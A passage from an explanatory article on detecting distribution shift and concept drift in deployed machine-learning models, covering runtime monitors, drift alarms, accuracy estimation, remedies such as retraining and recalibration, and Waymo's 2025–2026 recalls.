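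Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that they ranked differently at detecting strange inputs than at detecting errors. One monitor draws a box around the range of features found in the training data and rejects anything outside it. Leaving out the training images that the network had misclassified made the box tighter and raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in the false alarm rate.

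### Three monitors for landing an aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined three kinds of monitor in a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained a small network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. The network made errors on 20.2% of the test images, under a strict standard for how accurately it had to outline the runway.

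The first monitor checks the operating domain, using the aircraft's position and angle to determine whether the plane is on a normal approach. The second, an OOD monitor, checks only the image and rejects it if its brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values or number of edges is extreme compared with the training images. The third, a model-scope monitor, draws boxes around the network's internal values for correct detections, as in Guérin and colleagues' work. Dario and colleagues would also put MSP, energy and Mahalanobis scores in this third group, because an alarm based on the network's own signals could mean either a strange image or a mistake by the network.

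The table gives each result as a share of all the test images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 40.8% of all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 8.2 points of errors on average, not much less than the monitors' 9.7. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that the monitors accepted. The OOD monitor alone was barely better than rejecting as many images at random, which would have caught 3.9 points. The model-scope monitor caught almost twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

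The results were very different when the researchers damaged the images. With heavy random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of them. The OOD monitor rejected every image, while the model-scope monitor caught only 4.7 of those 81.6 percentage points. The model-scope monitor depends on the network's internal values, which the noise also disturbs. With light noise, the OOD monitor rejected almost every image, although the network was right on 68% of them. It was also weak against one kind of blur, catching only 6.0 of 38.6 percentage points of error at medium strength.

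Dario and colleagues conclude that the three monitors complement each other but reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems. The OOD monitor is deliberately simple, so a more sophisticated one might perform better. The test still shows why the choice of goal matters, because the OOD monitor recognised damaged images well but, on ordinary images, was a poor indicator of whether the network had found the runway.

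### Why changed answers go undetected

None of these methods, including ensembles and generative models, can detect pure concept drift. In the town signs example, the photographs look the same before and after the speed limit falls, so every score stays the same.

A monitor that looks for likely errors instead of unfamiliar inputs still misses a change in the law. When the law changes, the town sign leaves the model's scope, because f(x) is still 50 but the correct answer is now 40. A model-scope monitor fitted before the change learned that the network handles such signs correctly, so it still accepts them. It would need a new correct answer from another source to detect the error.

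Combining several scores doesn't help with this either, though it can reveal other changes. Jaziri and colleagues proved that when different inputs can get the same score, different distributions of inputs can produce the same pattern of scores. For example, if foggy signs and scratched signs both score 7, replacing one with the other doesn't change the scores. Their method uses many measurements of each input to tell such cases apart. But if the speed limit in towns changed, all of these measurements of a town sign would stay the same.

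Engineers could add the date to the input, but every date after training is new. A detector that reacted to the date would therefore flag every sign, whether or not its meaning had changed.

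## How is drift detected, and told apart from a few strange inputs?

An out-of-distribution detector checks one input at a time, while a drift alarm checks a large group of recent inputs. Some drift alarms compare recent inputs with reference inputs, usually from training or the weeks after launch, and need no correct answers. Others track the model's errors, so they have to wait until the correct answers are known. That can take a long time, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation, and it learns of a loan default months after lending the money.

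### Comparing two batches of inputs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of a single number, such as the brightness of each road image. Let F_ref(x) be the share of reference images with a brightness of x or less, and F_new(x) the same share for recent images. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|.

If 50% of the reference images have a brightness of 100 or less, but 58% of the recent ones do, D is at least 0.08.

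Two samples from the same distribution also differ a little by chance. For two samples of n images each, a threshold for D of about 1.36 × √(2/n) gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With 100,000 images in each sample, the threshold is about 0.006, and chance alone typically produces a D of about 0.004.

Now suppose that one recent image in 1,000 is strange and the rest are as before. If G(x) is the share of strange images with a brightness of x or less, then

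F_new(x) − F_ref(x) = 0.001 × [G(x) − F_ref(x)].

The bracket can't exceed 1 in absolute value, so the 100 strange images move the gap by at most 0.001. The test will normally miss them, even if every one is completely black. The threshold falls to 0.001 only when each sample has about 3.7 million images. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation for a data-checking library, warns of this dilution and recommends also scoring inputs individually.

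The same test can react to changes that don't matter. If a new lens brightens every image by 2% of a standard deviation, and brightness follows a bell curve, the gap grows to about 0.008. That is usually enough to set off an alarm, although the model probably reads the signs as well as before. Collecting more data makes such alarms more likely, because the threshold falls as the sample grows. One of DataEval's other tests treats every batch as if it had at most 75 images, so it ignores shifts in the average smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations.

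Whether a change in the inputs does harm also depends on how steeply the model's output changes in the direction the inputs are moving, as Landers (2026) shows in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*. For example, a sign reader that ignores brightness can tolerate a lot of drift in brightness.

Testing one number at a time also misses changes in how the numbers relate to each other. Engineers can instead train a classifier to tell recent inputs from reference inputs, and treat its success as a sign of drift. But no comparison of inputs can detect pure concept drift, and neither can single-input scores. When only the meaning of a town sign changes, D changes only by chance. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a study of models that rank shares, proves a related limit for scores that predict a model's errors. If only the correct answers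 change, no way of combining those scores across a batch detects the change better than guessing.

In practice, input-based alarms may still warn of concept drift. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that they rely on inputs and answers often changing at the same time. For example, a hospital that adopts new treatment guidelines may also order different tests, which would show up in the inputs.

### Watching the error rate

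The Drift Detection Method (DDM) is one of the best-known ways to detect drift from a model's errors. It assumes that if the distribution stays the same, the error rate shouldn't rise as more examples come in. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) traces this assumption to learning theory.

*From XAI to MLOps* (2024) sets out the calculation. Each time a correct answer arrives, DDM updates the error rate so far, p_i, and its standard deviation,

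s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i),

where i is the number of predictions checked. It also remembers the values p_min and s_min from the model's best period, when p_i + s_i was lowest. It then compares the current values with two limits:

- warning if p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 s_min
- drift if p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

When the error rate reaches the warning level, DDM starts building a new model while the old one keeps making predictions, according to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020). If the error rate reaches the drift level, the new model can replace the old one.

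Suppose people have checked 10,000 of the sign reader's answers and found 200 errors. Then p = 2% and s = 0.14%, and if this is the best period so far, the warning limit is 2.28% and the drift limit is 2.42%. A new law then raises the error rate to 6%. After about 360 more checked signs, p + s reaches the warning limit, and after about 740 it reaches the drift limit. By then the model has made about 44 errors since the change, instead of the usual 15. If people check 100 signs a day, the alarm comes after about a week.

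DDM gets slower to detect drift as its record gets longer, because p_i averages over the whole history. With a million checked signs instead of 10,000, and the same 2% error rate, it would need about 7,000 new signs to reach the drift limit. ADWIN, another detector, avoids this by keeping a window of recent results and testing whether the error rate differs between the older and newer parts.

Choosing a detector is partly guesswork. Khan and Sadaoui (2026) compared 15 detectors in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, retraining a model whenever a detector signaled drift. Among the five that track errors in roughly the way DDM does, FTDD gave the best results on artificial data with sudden changes but the worst on two real datasets, of electricity prices and network traffic.

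Error-based alarms are also poor at detecting a few strange inputs. If one sign in 1,000 is strange and the model misreads every strange one, the total error rate rises only from 2% to 2.1%, which is below both of DDM's limits in the example. These alarms can also miss concept drift if the law changes the meaning of a sign that the model was already misreading. For such reasons, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes them as generally unsuitable for monitoring the data rather than the model.

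### Alarms for harmful changes only

An ideal alarm would go off only when accuracy falls by more than users can accept. A simple approach is to test the error rate every day, but the false alarms add up. If each daily test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days is over 99%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas solved this problem for cases where correct answers are available, in a test that later researchers have built on. It calculates an upper limit U for the model's original error rate and a lower limit L_t for its average error rate since launch. It raises an alarm when

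L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the increase that users will tolerate. The lower limit is wide enough to hold at every moment simultaneously, so engineers can check it as often as they like. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level chosen in advance, whatever kind of shift occurs.

This guarantee applies to the average since launch, which can hide a recent decline. If a model's error rate is 2% for two years and 6% after that, its average takes another eight months to reach 3%.

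The test also needs a steady supply of correct answers. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replaced these with a second model that predicts how large the first model's error will be on each input. They used labelled data to choose a cut-off for these predictions, then tracked how many new inputs had predictions above it. The second model didn't have to be accurate. In tests on four datasets, such models explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but the inputs above the cut-off still included 40% to 90% of the large errors.

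False alarms stay under control as long as the inputs that the second model wrongly flags don't become more common than they were in the reference data. The researchers found only small violations of this assumption in realistic tests. But even when it holds, the method can miss concept drift. The second model learned to predict small errors for town signs, and it will keep doing so after the speed limit changes, so there will be no alarm.

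*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement instead. Its method, D3M, trains a network whose last layer represents many plausible versions of the model. For a batch of familiar inputs, D3M draws a sample of versions and records the highest rate at which any of them differs from the model's normal answers. Repeating this for many batches shows how much disagreement is usual. Once the model is in use, D3M raises an alarm if the rate for a new batch exceeds the rates for, say, 90% of the familiar batches.

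The model was known to do worse on tissue images from other hospitals, and D3M detected this in 89% of trials with batches of 10 images and 99% with batches of 50. Detection rates were lower, at 40% and 74%, on a newly collected set of photographs resembling CIFAR-10. On heart disease records, the results varied widely between training runs. A model trained on hospital records from before 2018 performed almost as well on later ones, and D3M raised few false alarms.

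The proof behind D3M assumes that the correct answer for each input is the same in training and in use. Concept drift violates this assumption. All the plausible versions of the sign reader learned that a town sign means 50, so they still agree after the right answer changes to 40.

### A few true answers and many guesses

A method from 2026 keeps some correct answers and stretches them further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a second model guess the answers for a large number of inputs, while people supply the true answers for a small number. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

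The estimated error rate is the rate judged by the guesses on the many inputs, plus a correction from the few inputs, which is the rate judged by true answers minus the rate judged by the guesses.

The second bracket corrects for bad guesses. Suppose the second model also still treats town signs as meaning 50. The sign reader's error rate is 2% when measured against the second model's guesses. On the signs people have checked, the error rate is 6% against the true answers and 2% against the guesses, so the correction adds 4 percentage points and the estimate becomes 6%.

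The researchers fed these estimates into the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, with one true answer and 15 guesses at each time step. In one experiment, they gradually added noise to an image classifier's input photographs. Its average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 using the true answers alone. A method without any true answers raised no alarm during the experiment. In another experiment, they monitored a small language model as its questions got harder. Its average error passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the guesses and 530 without them.

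The gain is modest, and all these alarms came late. The researchers also allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25% in their standard settings, which is high for a system that would stop a service. Better guesses led to earlier alarms. With GPT-4.1 guessing the answers, the average alarm for the language model came at step 450, compared with 509 when a much smaller model guessed.

Unlike D3M, this method can detect concept drift, as long as the checked inputs are a random sample of current inputs and the people checking them use the current rules. If the checkers haven't heard about the new speed limit, their "true" answers will be wrong in the same way as the model's.

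### Estimating accuracy without labels

An alarm means only that accuracy has probably fallen. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a simple way to estimate the new accuracy. If the sign reader misreads 2% of held-out signs, engineers find the confidence level that 2% of those signs fall below. If that level is 60% and 5% of recent signs fall below it, the estimated error rate is 5%. The estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across a range of image and text datasets.

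The method assumes that the link between low confidence and errors stays the same. Concept drift breaks this link, because the model reads town signs with the same confidence as before.

Garg and colleagues also proved that every method must make some such assumption. Even perfect knowledge of the old distribution and the new inputs isn't enough to determine accuracy unless something else fixes the new correct answers. In the smudged speed-limit sign example, 30 signs were nine times as common as 80 signs in the training data, so the model reads the smudge as 30. In the new images, clear 80 signs are nine times as common as clear 30 signs. The same unlabelled images could result from covariate shift or label shift. Under covariate shift, a smudged sign is still a 30 nine times in ten, so the model is wrong on 10% of smudged signs. Under label shift, it is an 80 nine times in ten, so the model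 is wrong on 90%.

Leest and colleagues measured what happens when engineers make the wrong assumption. They used a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. They then made the customers' recorded listening fall in different ways. In one case, the data contained more customers who actually listened less. In another, the software failed to match half of the customers to their listening records and filled in zeros. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

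| What changed | Assume F1 is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting gives more weight to old customers who resemble the new ones, which is right if the customers have changed but similar customers still behave alike. Optimal transport pairs new records with old ones and assigns the old outcomes to the new records, which is right if only the way the data is recorded has changed. Each method worked well when its assumption held, but otherwise its estimate was worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

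Their own method reproduces both kinds of change in old labelled data and scores the model on the result. When the subscription data had missing values, the method cut the average error in the F1 estimate from 0.11 to 0.07. It requires information about which part of the software failed, and it can't reproduce changes that don't appear in the unaffected data. In a simulated twelve-week deployment, it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled.

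### Finding the cause of an alarm

After an alarm, a quick check is to run the deployed system on its original test images and compare its answers with the original labels. If its score has dropped from 98% to 93%, the system itself must have changed, because the images and labels are the same as before. Perhaps an update was faulty or a provider replaced the model. If it still scores 98%, the cause lies in the recent data or in how people are judging the answers.

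An engineer who has labelled data from every period can score the deployed model on each period separately, as Holzinger and Colletti did, and see roughly when its accuracy began to fall. If accuracy was already low in the first week of service, drift is not the cause, and the model probably never suited the place where the company installed it.

Next, engineers can use single-input scores to sort recent signs into familiar and unfamiliar groups, but people need to check the flagged signs because most of the alarms are false. The engineers then compare each group's error rate and share of the total with the figures from launch. If the error rate on familiar signs hasn't changed but unfamiliar signs have become much more common, the unfamiliar signs explain the decline. If the error rate on familiar signs has risen, something else is wrong. This doesn't take many labels. Among 400 familiar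 signs, an error rate of 2% means about 8 errors and 6% means about 24.

A rise in errors on familiar inputs can look like concept drift when the fault is in the data pipeline, the software that prepares the model's inputs. In the subscription example, a recorded listening time of zero used to mean that a customer had lost interest. After the matching failure, it was often recorded for someone who listened every day. The same input now led to a different outcome, although no customer had changed. Engineers can look for missing values, failed matches, outdated copies of the data, and changes of units or software version. To test whether the pipeline has changed, they can also run old raw data through it and compare the result with the inputs stored at the time.

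A visible fault isn't always the main cause of a model's errors. In week 6 of the simulated deployment by Leest and colleagues, a large share of customer profiles failed to match, but fixing this would hardly have helped the model. Correcting how the software classified payment methods would have helped most. Engineers should therefore test how much accuracy a repair restores before concluding that they have found the cause.

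If the pipeline is sound, the remaining check is to collect new labels for familiar inputs. People can relabel old photographs of road signs under today's rules. If some labels change, as those of the town signs would, that is concept drift. A hospital can't relabel old patients, because their outcomes are already fixed, but it can compare recent patients with earlier ones who had similar records, using the same definition of the disease for both. A change in the share who have the disease is also concept drift. For example, COVID-19 made bacterial sepsis less likely for patients with the same readings.

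When the fresh labels match the old ones, engineers can split the familiar inputs further, for example into day and night. If the error rate in each group hasn't changed since launch but night images have become more common, the drift is in the mix of inputs, as in the Norwegian winter.

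## Which remedies work for which failure?

Retraining, the obvious response when a deployed model starts making mistakes, fixes only some of the possible causes. For example, it would not have fixed the mismatch in data sources behind the University of Michigan's infection model. The table matches the main remedies to the two basic problems.

| Remedy | Unfamiliar inputs | Familiar inputs with new answers | Main cost |
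|---|---|---|---|
| Wider or simulated training data | Helps with cases like those added | No help if the labels are old | Somebody has to think of the case |
| Abstaining or handing over | Helps if the system notices the input | No help | False alarms and staff time |
| Narrower operating domain | Helps if the conditions can be recognised in advance | Helps in the same way | Lost service |
| Recalibration | Little help | Helps if the probabilities are all off in a similar way | Recent labels |
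| Retraining on recent data | Little help with rare events | Helps once the new answers outweigh the old | Slow labels, new faults |
| Continual learning | Little help with rare events | Helps, often sooner | Forgetting |

### Rare events are rare in recent data too

Suppose a road floods on average once every three years, at random times. The chance that the latest month of driving data includes a flood there is

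1 − e^(−1/36) ≈ 2.7%.

Even a full year of data has only a 28% chance of including a flood, so a car company that retrains its model every month on the previous month's driving will nearly always train it on no floods. Retraining can even make the problem worse if the recent data replace the old. For example, if engineers replace 10 million old images, including 100 of flattened stop signs, with the latest million, the new set will include only about 10 flattened signs.

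Engineers can instead search years of recordings for rare cases and add them to the training data. This works as long as they know what to search for, but it distorts the frequencies the model learns. Suppose they copy images of flattened stop signs until these make up one training image in 100, when the true figure is one in 100,000. The model's odds for a flattened stop sign then come out about a thousand times too high. If a dark shape on the verge has a 0.1% chance of being a flattened stop sign, the model assigns it a probability of about 50%, and the car may brake for it. Engineers can correct the odds afterwards, since they know how many copies they made.

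Simulation can supply cases that are too dangerous to stage, such as a child running out from behind a bus. It also lets engineers vary one thing at a time, so they can see how deep the water has to be before the car stops. But simulated water may differ from real water in ways that a model picks up, and then moving from simulation to the road is a distribution shift. Engineers usually guard against this by keeping the few real examples out of training and using them as a test. A handful of real floods can reveal a gross failure, but they can't establish that a car handles 99% of floods.

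Adding training examples mostly helps with inputs that resemble them, as with outlier exposure. The resemblance doesn't have to be on the surface, though, since training Claude on ethical advice improved its conduct in tests that looked quite different.

### Passing the decision to somebody else

A model that abstains on a strange input avoids a wrong answer, but somebody or something else then has to deal with it. Let q be the chance that the model is wrong, H the harm of a wrong answer and C the cost of a handover to a person who gets it right. Handing over is worthwhile if

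q × H > C.

If a misread sign does 100 times as much harm as a handover, the model should hand over whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%. But that chance is hardest to estimate on unfamiliar inputs.

Staff time can be a large part of C. The detector in the earlier example raised about 50 false alarms a day in a car that read a thousand signs. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would send about 50,000 needless requests a day. At 30 seconds each, that is about 417 hours of work, or 52 people on eight-hour shifts. People who see thousands of false alarms may also stop looking carefully and miss real ones.

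A hospital system can leave a scan in a queue for a radiologist, but a car traveling at 65 miles per hour has to act while it waits for an answer. It needs a safe fallback, such as slowing down or pulling over. Stopping in a live freeway lane might be more dangerous than driving past a sign it couldn't read.

Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs doesn't help with the town sign, because the photograph still looks ordinary after the speed limit changes, so it doesn't trigger a handover.

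### Staying out of trouble

A company can also narrow the operating domain, for example by keeping its cars off Alpine passes or out of towns where they get the speed limits wrong. This needs no new model and takes effect as soon as the company changes its maps. It works even when nobody knows the cause of a failure, and it is the only remedy in the table that helps with both problems in much the same way.

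The company has to recognise the excluded conditions before the car enters them. A map shows where the passes are, and a forecast gives some warning of a flood, but no list of exclusions covers a sofa that has just fallen off a lorry. A broad exclusion also rules out many trips that would have gone well. It can move risk elsewhere too, since a passenger who can't take the freeway may spend longer on city streets with junctions and pedestrians.

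### Correcting the probabilities

In recalibration, engineers keep the model and adjust its probabilities to match recent outcomes. A common version works on the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and replaces them with

a + b × (old log-odds).

The number a moves all the probabilities up or down, and b stretches them apart or pulls them together. Estimating only these two numbers takes far fewer labels than retraining. The deterioration model that Kopanitsa followed ended up with a calibration slope of 0.71. Setting b to 0.71 and a to zero turns a predicted risk of 90% into 83%, and one of 10% into 17%.

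Recalibration works well for a model like the one in Perth, which still ranked patients well but no longer predicted accurately how many beds the hospital would need. It works less well when only some patients have changed. When COVID-19 arrived, for example, using the same a and b for everyone would have lowered the predicted risk of bacterial sepsis even for patients whose symptoms had nothing to do with the virus. Recalibration also can't recover information that the model doesn't use, and it leaves patients in the same order as long as b is positive.

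Recalibrating a model on familiar data may also do harm on unfamiliar inputs, as it did for one of the image classifiers that Hekler and colleagues tested on corrupted pictures.

### Retraining when the answers change

Retraining can repair concept drift, but only if the training data contain enough examples with the new answers. Suppose a company always trains its sign reader on the latest twelve months of photographs, with the labels that were right when each was taken, and photographs of town signs arrive evenly through the year. One month after the speed limit changes from 50 to 40, eleven-twelfths of the town signs in the data still have the label 50. The old and new photographs look the same, so the retrained model gives 50 a probability of about 92%. The label 40 doesn't become more likely than 50 until more than six months after the change.

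Training only on the latest month's photographs would fix the town sign error at once, but it would discard last winter's photographs of snow. It is better to keep the old photographs and change their labels. Better still, the model can output only "town sign", and the software can look up the speed limit in a table that somebody edits on the day the law changes. Hospitals seldom have such an easy fix, because they can't relabel data from past patients.

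Slow labels limit how up to date a model can be. If a bank needs twelve months to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it retrains every three months, the newest loan in the current model's training data is always between 12 and 15 months old. Even with weekly retraining, that loan would be about a year old. The old model may also have influenced the labels. In the earlier sepsis example, a new model trained on the records would put the flagged patients' risk at 30%, although it is 60% without early antibiotics.

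Retraining on a fixed schedule is simple, but it can leave a failing model in place until the next date or replace one that was working well. Retraining after an alarm avoids some needless replacements, but it depends on the alarm, and the alarms that can detect concept drift need labels too. Either way, each new model can have new faults, so engineers have to test it on both old and recent cases before releasing it.

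### Learning continually and forgetting

In continual learning, engineers keep adjusting the existing model as new examples arrive instead of training a new one from scratch. This usually takes less computation, and the model can follow a gradual change closely. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting. Each adjustment reduces the error on new examples without preserving how the same weights handled older ones. After six months of learning from summer traffic, a model that reads road signs may get worse at reading snow-covered ones.

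One protection is replay, which mixes stored old examples in with the new ones. Another, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old data:

loss = (loss on new examples) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ measures how important that weight was, and λ sets how strongly to protect the old behaviour. If λ is too small the model forgets, and if it is too large the model can't learn.

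Concept drift makes the choice harder, because engineers want the model to forget that a town sign means a speed limit of 50 but still remember what a stop sign looks like under snow. Replaying old town signs with their old labels teaches the model the wrong answer again. Engineers therefore have to decide which old examples are still correct, which again requires current labels.

### A flooded road and some closed lanes

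Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, used several of these remedies on its robotaxis in 2026. On 20 April, one of its cars, which was empty, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo described the event in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

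The same day, Waymo narrowed its operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with a higher risk of floods on faster roads. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles, which here meant changing how they operate. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the form in May.

An out-of-distribution detector would have added little, because the car had already detected the water. The failure was in the decision to keep driving. Waymo left the form's cause field blank, so we don't know whether its engineers had trained or tested the system on floods like this one. The recall covers equipment dating back to March 2022, which suggests a weakness present from the start more than a recent decline. This evidence is weak, since Waymo may not have tried to work out which versions were affected.

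The trouble on freeways lasted longer. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), also filed by Waymo, covers the events of April and May, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the counts for the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Entries | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six, into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Freeway restrictions, then better information about closures |
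| 18 May | Seven, between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area | Freeway restrictions, new software from 16 June, return to freeways from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight, into closed lanes | An update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three, into closed lanes | California's freeway ban, a national halt and a recall |

In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs closing the ramps. Waymo says that when its cars entered construction zones in May, the system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These faults need different repairs. More training images of cones might help a car that doesn't recognise a closure, but not one that recognises it and still gives priority to avoiding another hazard. The June software addressed both faults and also made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo added more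 help from remote staff and better ways to identify planned closures, which don't depend on the car recognising anything.

Waymo's 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the department cited repeated entries into active construction zones, including by three cars on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and a car that seemed to try to get around a police traffic break. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has an effective fix. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)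 reports that Waymo soon stopped freeway driving across the country. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet.

One recall concerns the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy for it. The other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating its software for that problem on 6 November.

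It takes time to find out whether a fix for a rare failure has worked. Eight entries in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. If an update changed nothing and entries happened independently, the chance of 14 days without one would be

e^(−14 × 8/37) ≈ 5%.

So Waymo would need about two weeks without an entry before it had reasonable evidence of any improvement, assuming its cars encountered as many closures as before. In practice it would need longer, because entries come in clusters. Of the 24 in the table, 15 happened on three days. The cars run much the same software, so a layout of cones that misleads one may well mislead the next. For a failure that happens once a year across a fleet, the same reasoning requires three years without a failure.

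### Did the school-bus fix work?

The cause is best documented for Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says its cars have features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. The system then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

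Waymo says this behaviour appeared only with that release, so performance got worse because of a bad update, not model drift. Retraining on recent traffic would have made little sense, since neither the buses nor the law had changed. Waymo changed the software to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus, and installed the update on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

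School authorities in Texas had also asked for a narrower operating domain. Their letter listed 19 incidents in Austin and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while pupils were travelling to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo about the letter. Waymo declined to suspend service because it thought the software fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

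Incidents continued after the fix. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is still investigating what caused those in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. It also includes Waymo's reply that the company has had no citations since March.

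The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after the fix is much longer than the period before. Suppose the faulty software caused 10 incidents a month for two months, and the corrected software caused three a month for the next ten. Then 30 of the 50 incidents, or 60%, came after the fix, although the monthly rate had fallen by 70%. But the fix clearly didn't end the incidents. Either it left some of the original fault in place or the cars had another reason to pass buses, and the two would need different repairs.

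### Why the crash record doesn't settle it

Waymo's overall safety figures are very good. The company claims 13 times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, with more than 170 million miles driven (TNW, *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*). By September 2026 it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes (Rivers). In December 2025 it claimed twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians (Bloomberg, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025).

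These figures are compatible with the recalls. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn's eleven closed-lane entries, so none of them count as crashes. A car could enter every closed lane it met and keep an excellent crash record as long as no worker was in the way. A total built up over many years also changes slowly after a recent change in performance. The crash record is good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on the roads and in the conditions where they have mostly driven, but it is weak evidence about any single rare situation, for the same reason that a test score gives no information about flattened signs.

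### What would classify the incidents

The closed lanes may have been out-of-distribution even though closures in general are common, because a particular arrangement of cones, trucks and lights may be new. Claims Journal reports that Waymo refers to unusual circumstances, but TNW objects that construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways, and it would be surprising if Waymo's training data had none.

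Waymo could check this by counting how many similar scenes its training and test data contained before each incident. If it finds hundreds, the system failed on familiar inputs, but if it finds none, the scene was probably out-of-distribution, and wider training data or simulation should help. Waymo could also check the logs to see whether the cars recognised the closure. If a car recognised the cones and drove between them anyway, the fault is in how it chooses its actions, and training it on more images of cones won't fix that.

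The counts in the table, 13 entries in spring and 11 in autumn, can't show whether performance declined, because the software changed in between and the counts aren't adjusted for how many closures the cars encountered. If cars running one unchanged version entered a rising share of closures, that would be evidence of model drift, but frequent updates leave little time to observe such a rise. A better test is to replay the recordings of each incident through older versions in simulation. If an older version stays out of the lane and a newer one enters it, an update caused the failure, as in August 2025. If every version enters it, the weakness was probably there from the start.

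Concept drift is the least likely explanation. A row of cones across a lane meant the same thing in November as in April.

### Duties before and after release

US law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA acts mostly after release, through recalls and investigations. The European Union's AI Act divides the work more explicitly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Article 15 requires makers to design these systems for an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to state the accuracy in the instructions. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article suggests backup or fail-safe plans for this. If a system keeps learning after release, its makers must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training.

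Article 72 requires makers to plan how they will monitor a system after release, and then to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Roughly, makers have to deal with unfamiliar inputs under Article 15 and should notice drift through the monitoring under Article 72. The two overlap, because Article 15 also requires consistent performance over the system's whole life, and monitoring may turn up inputs that nobody tested.

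Neither article's duties apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Cars are mostly outside these two articles anyway, because the Act leaves them to separate EU rules for approving vehicles.

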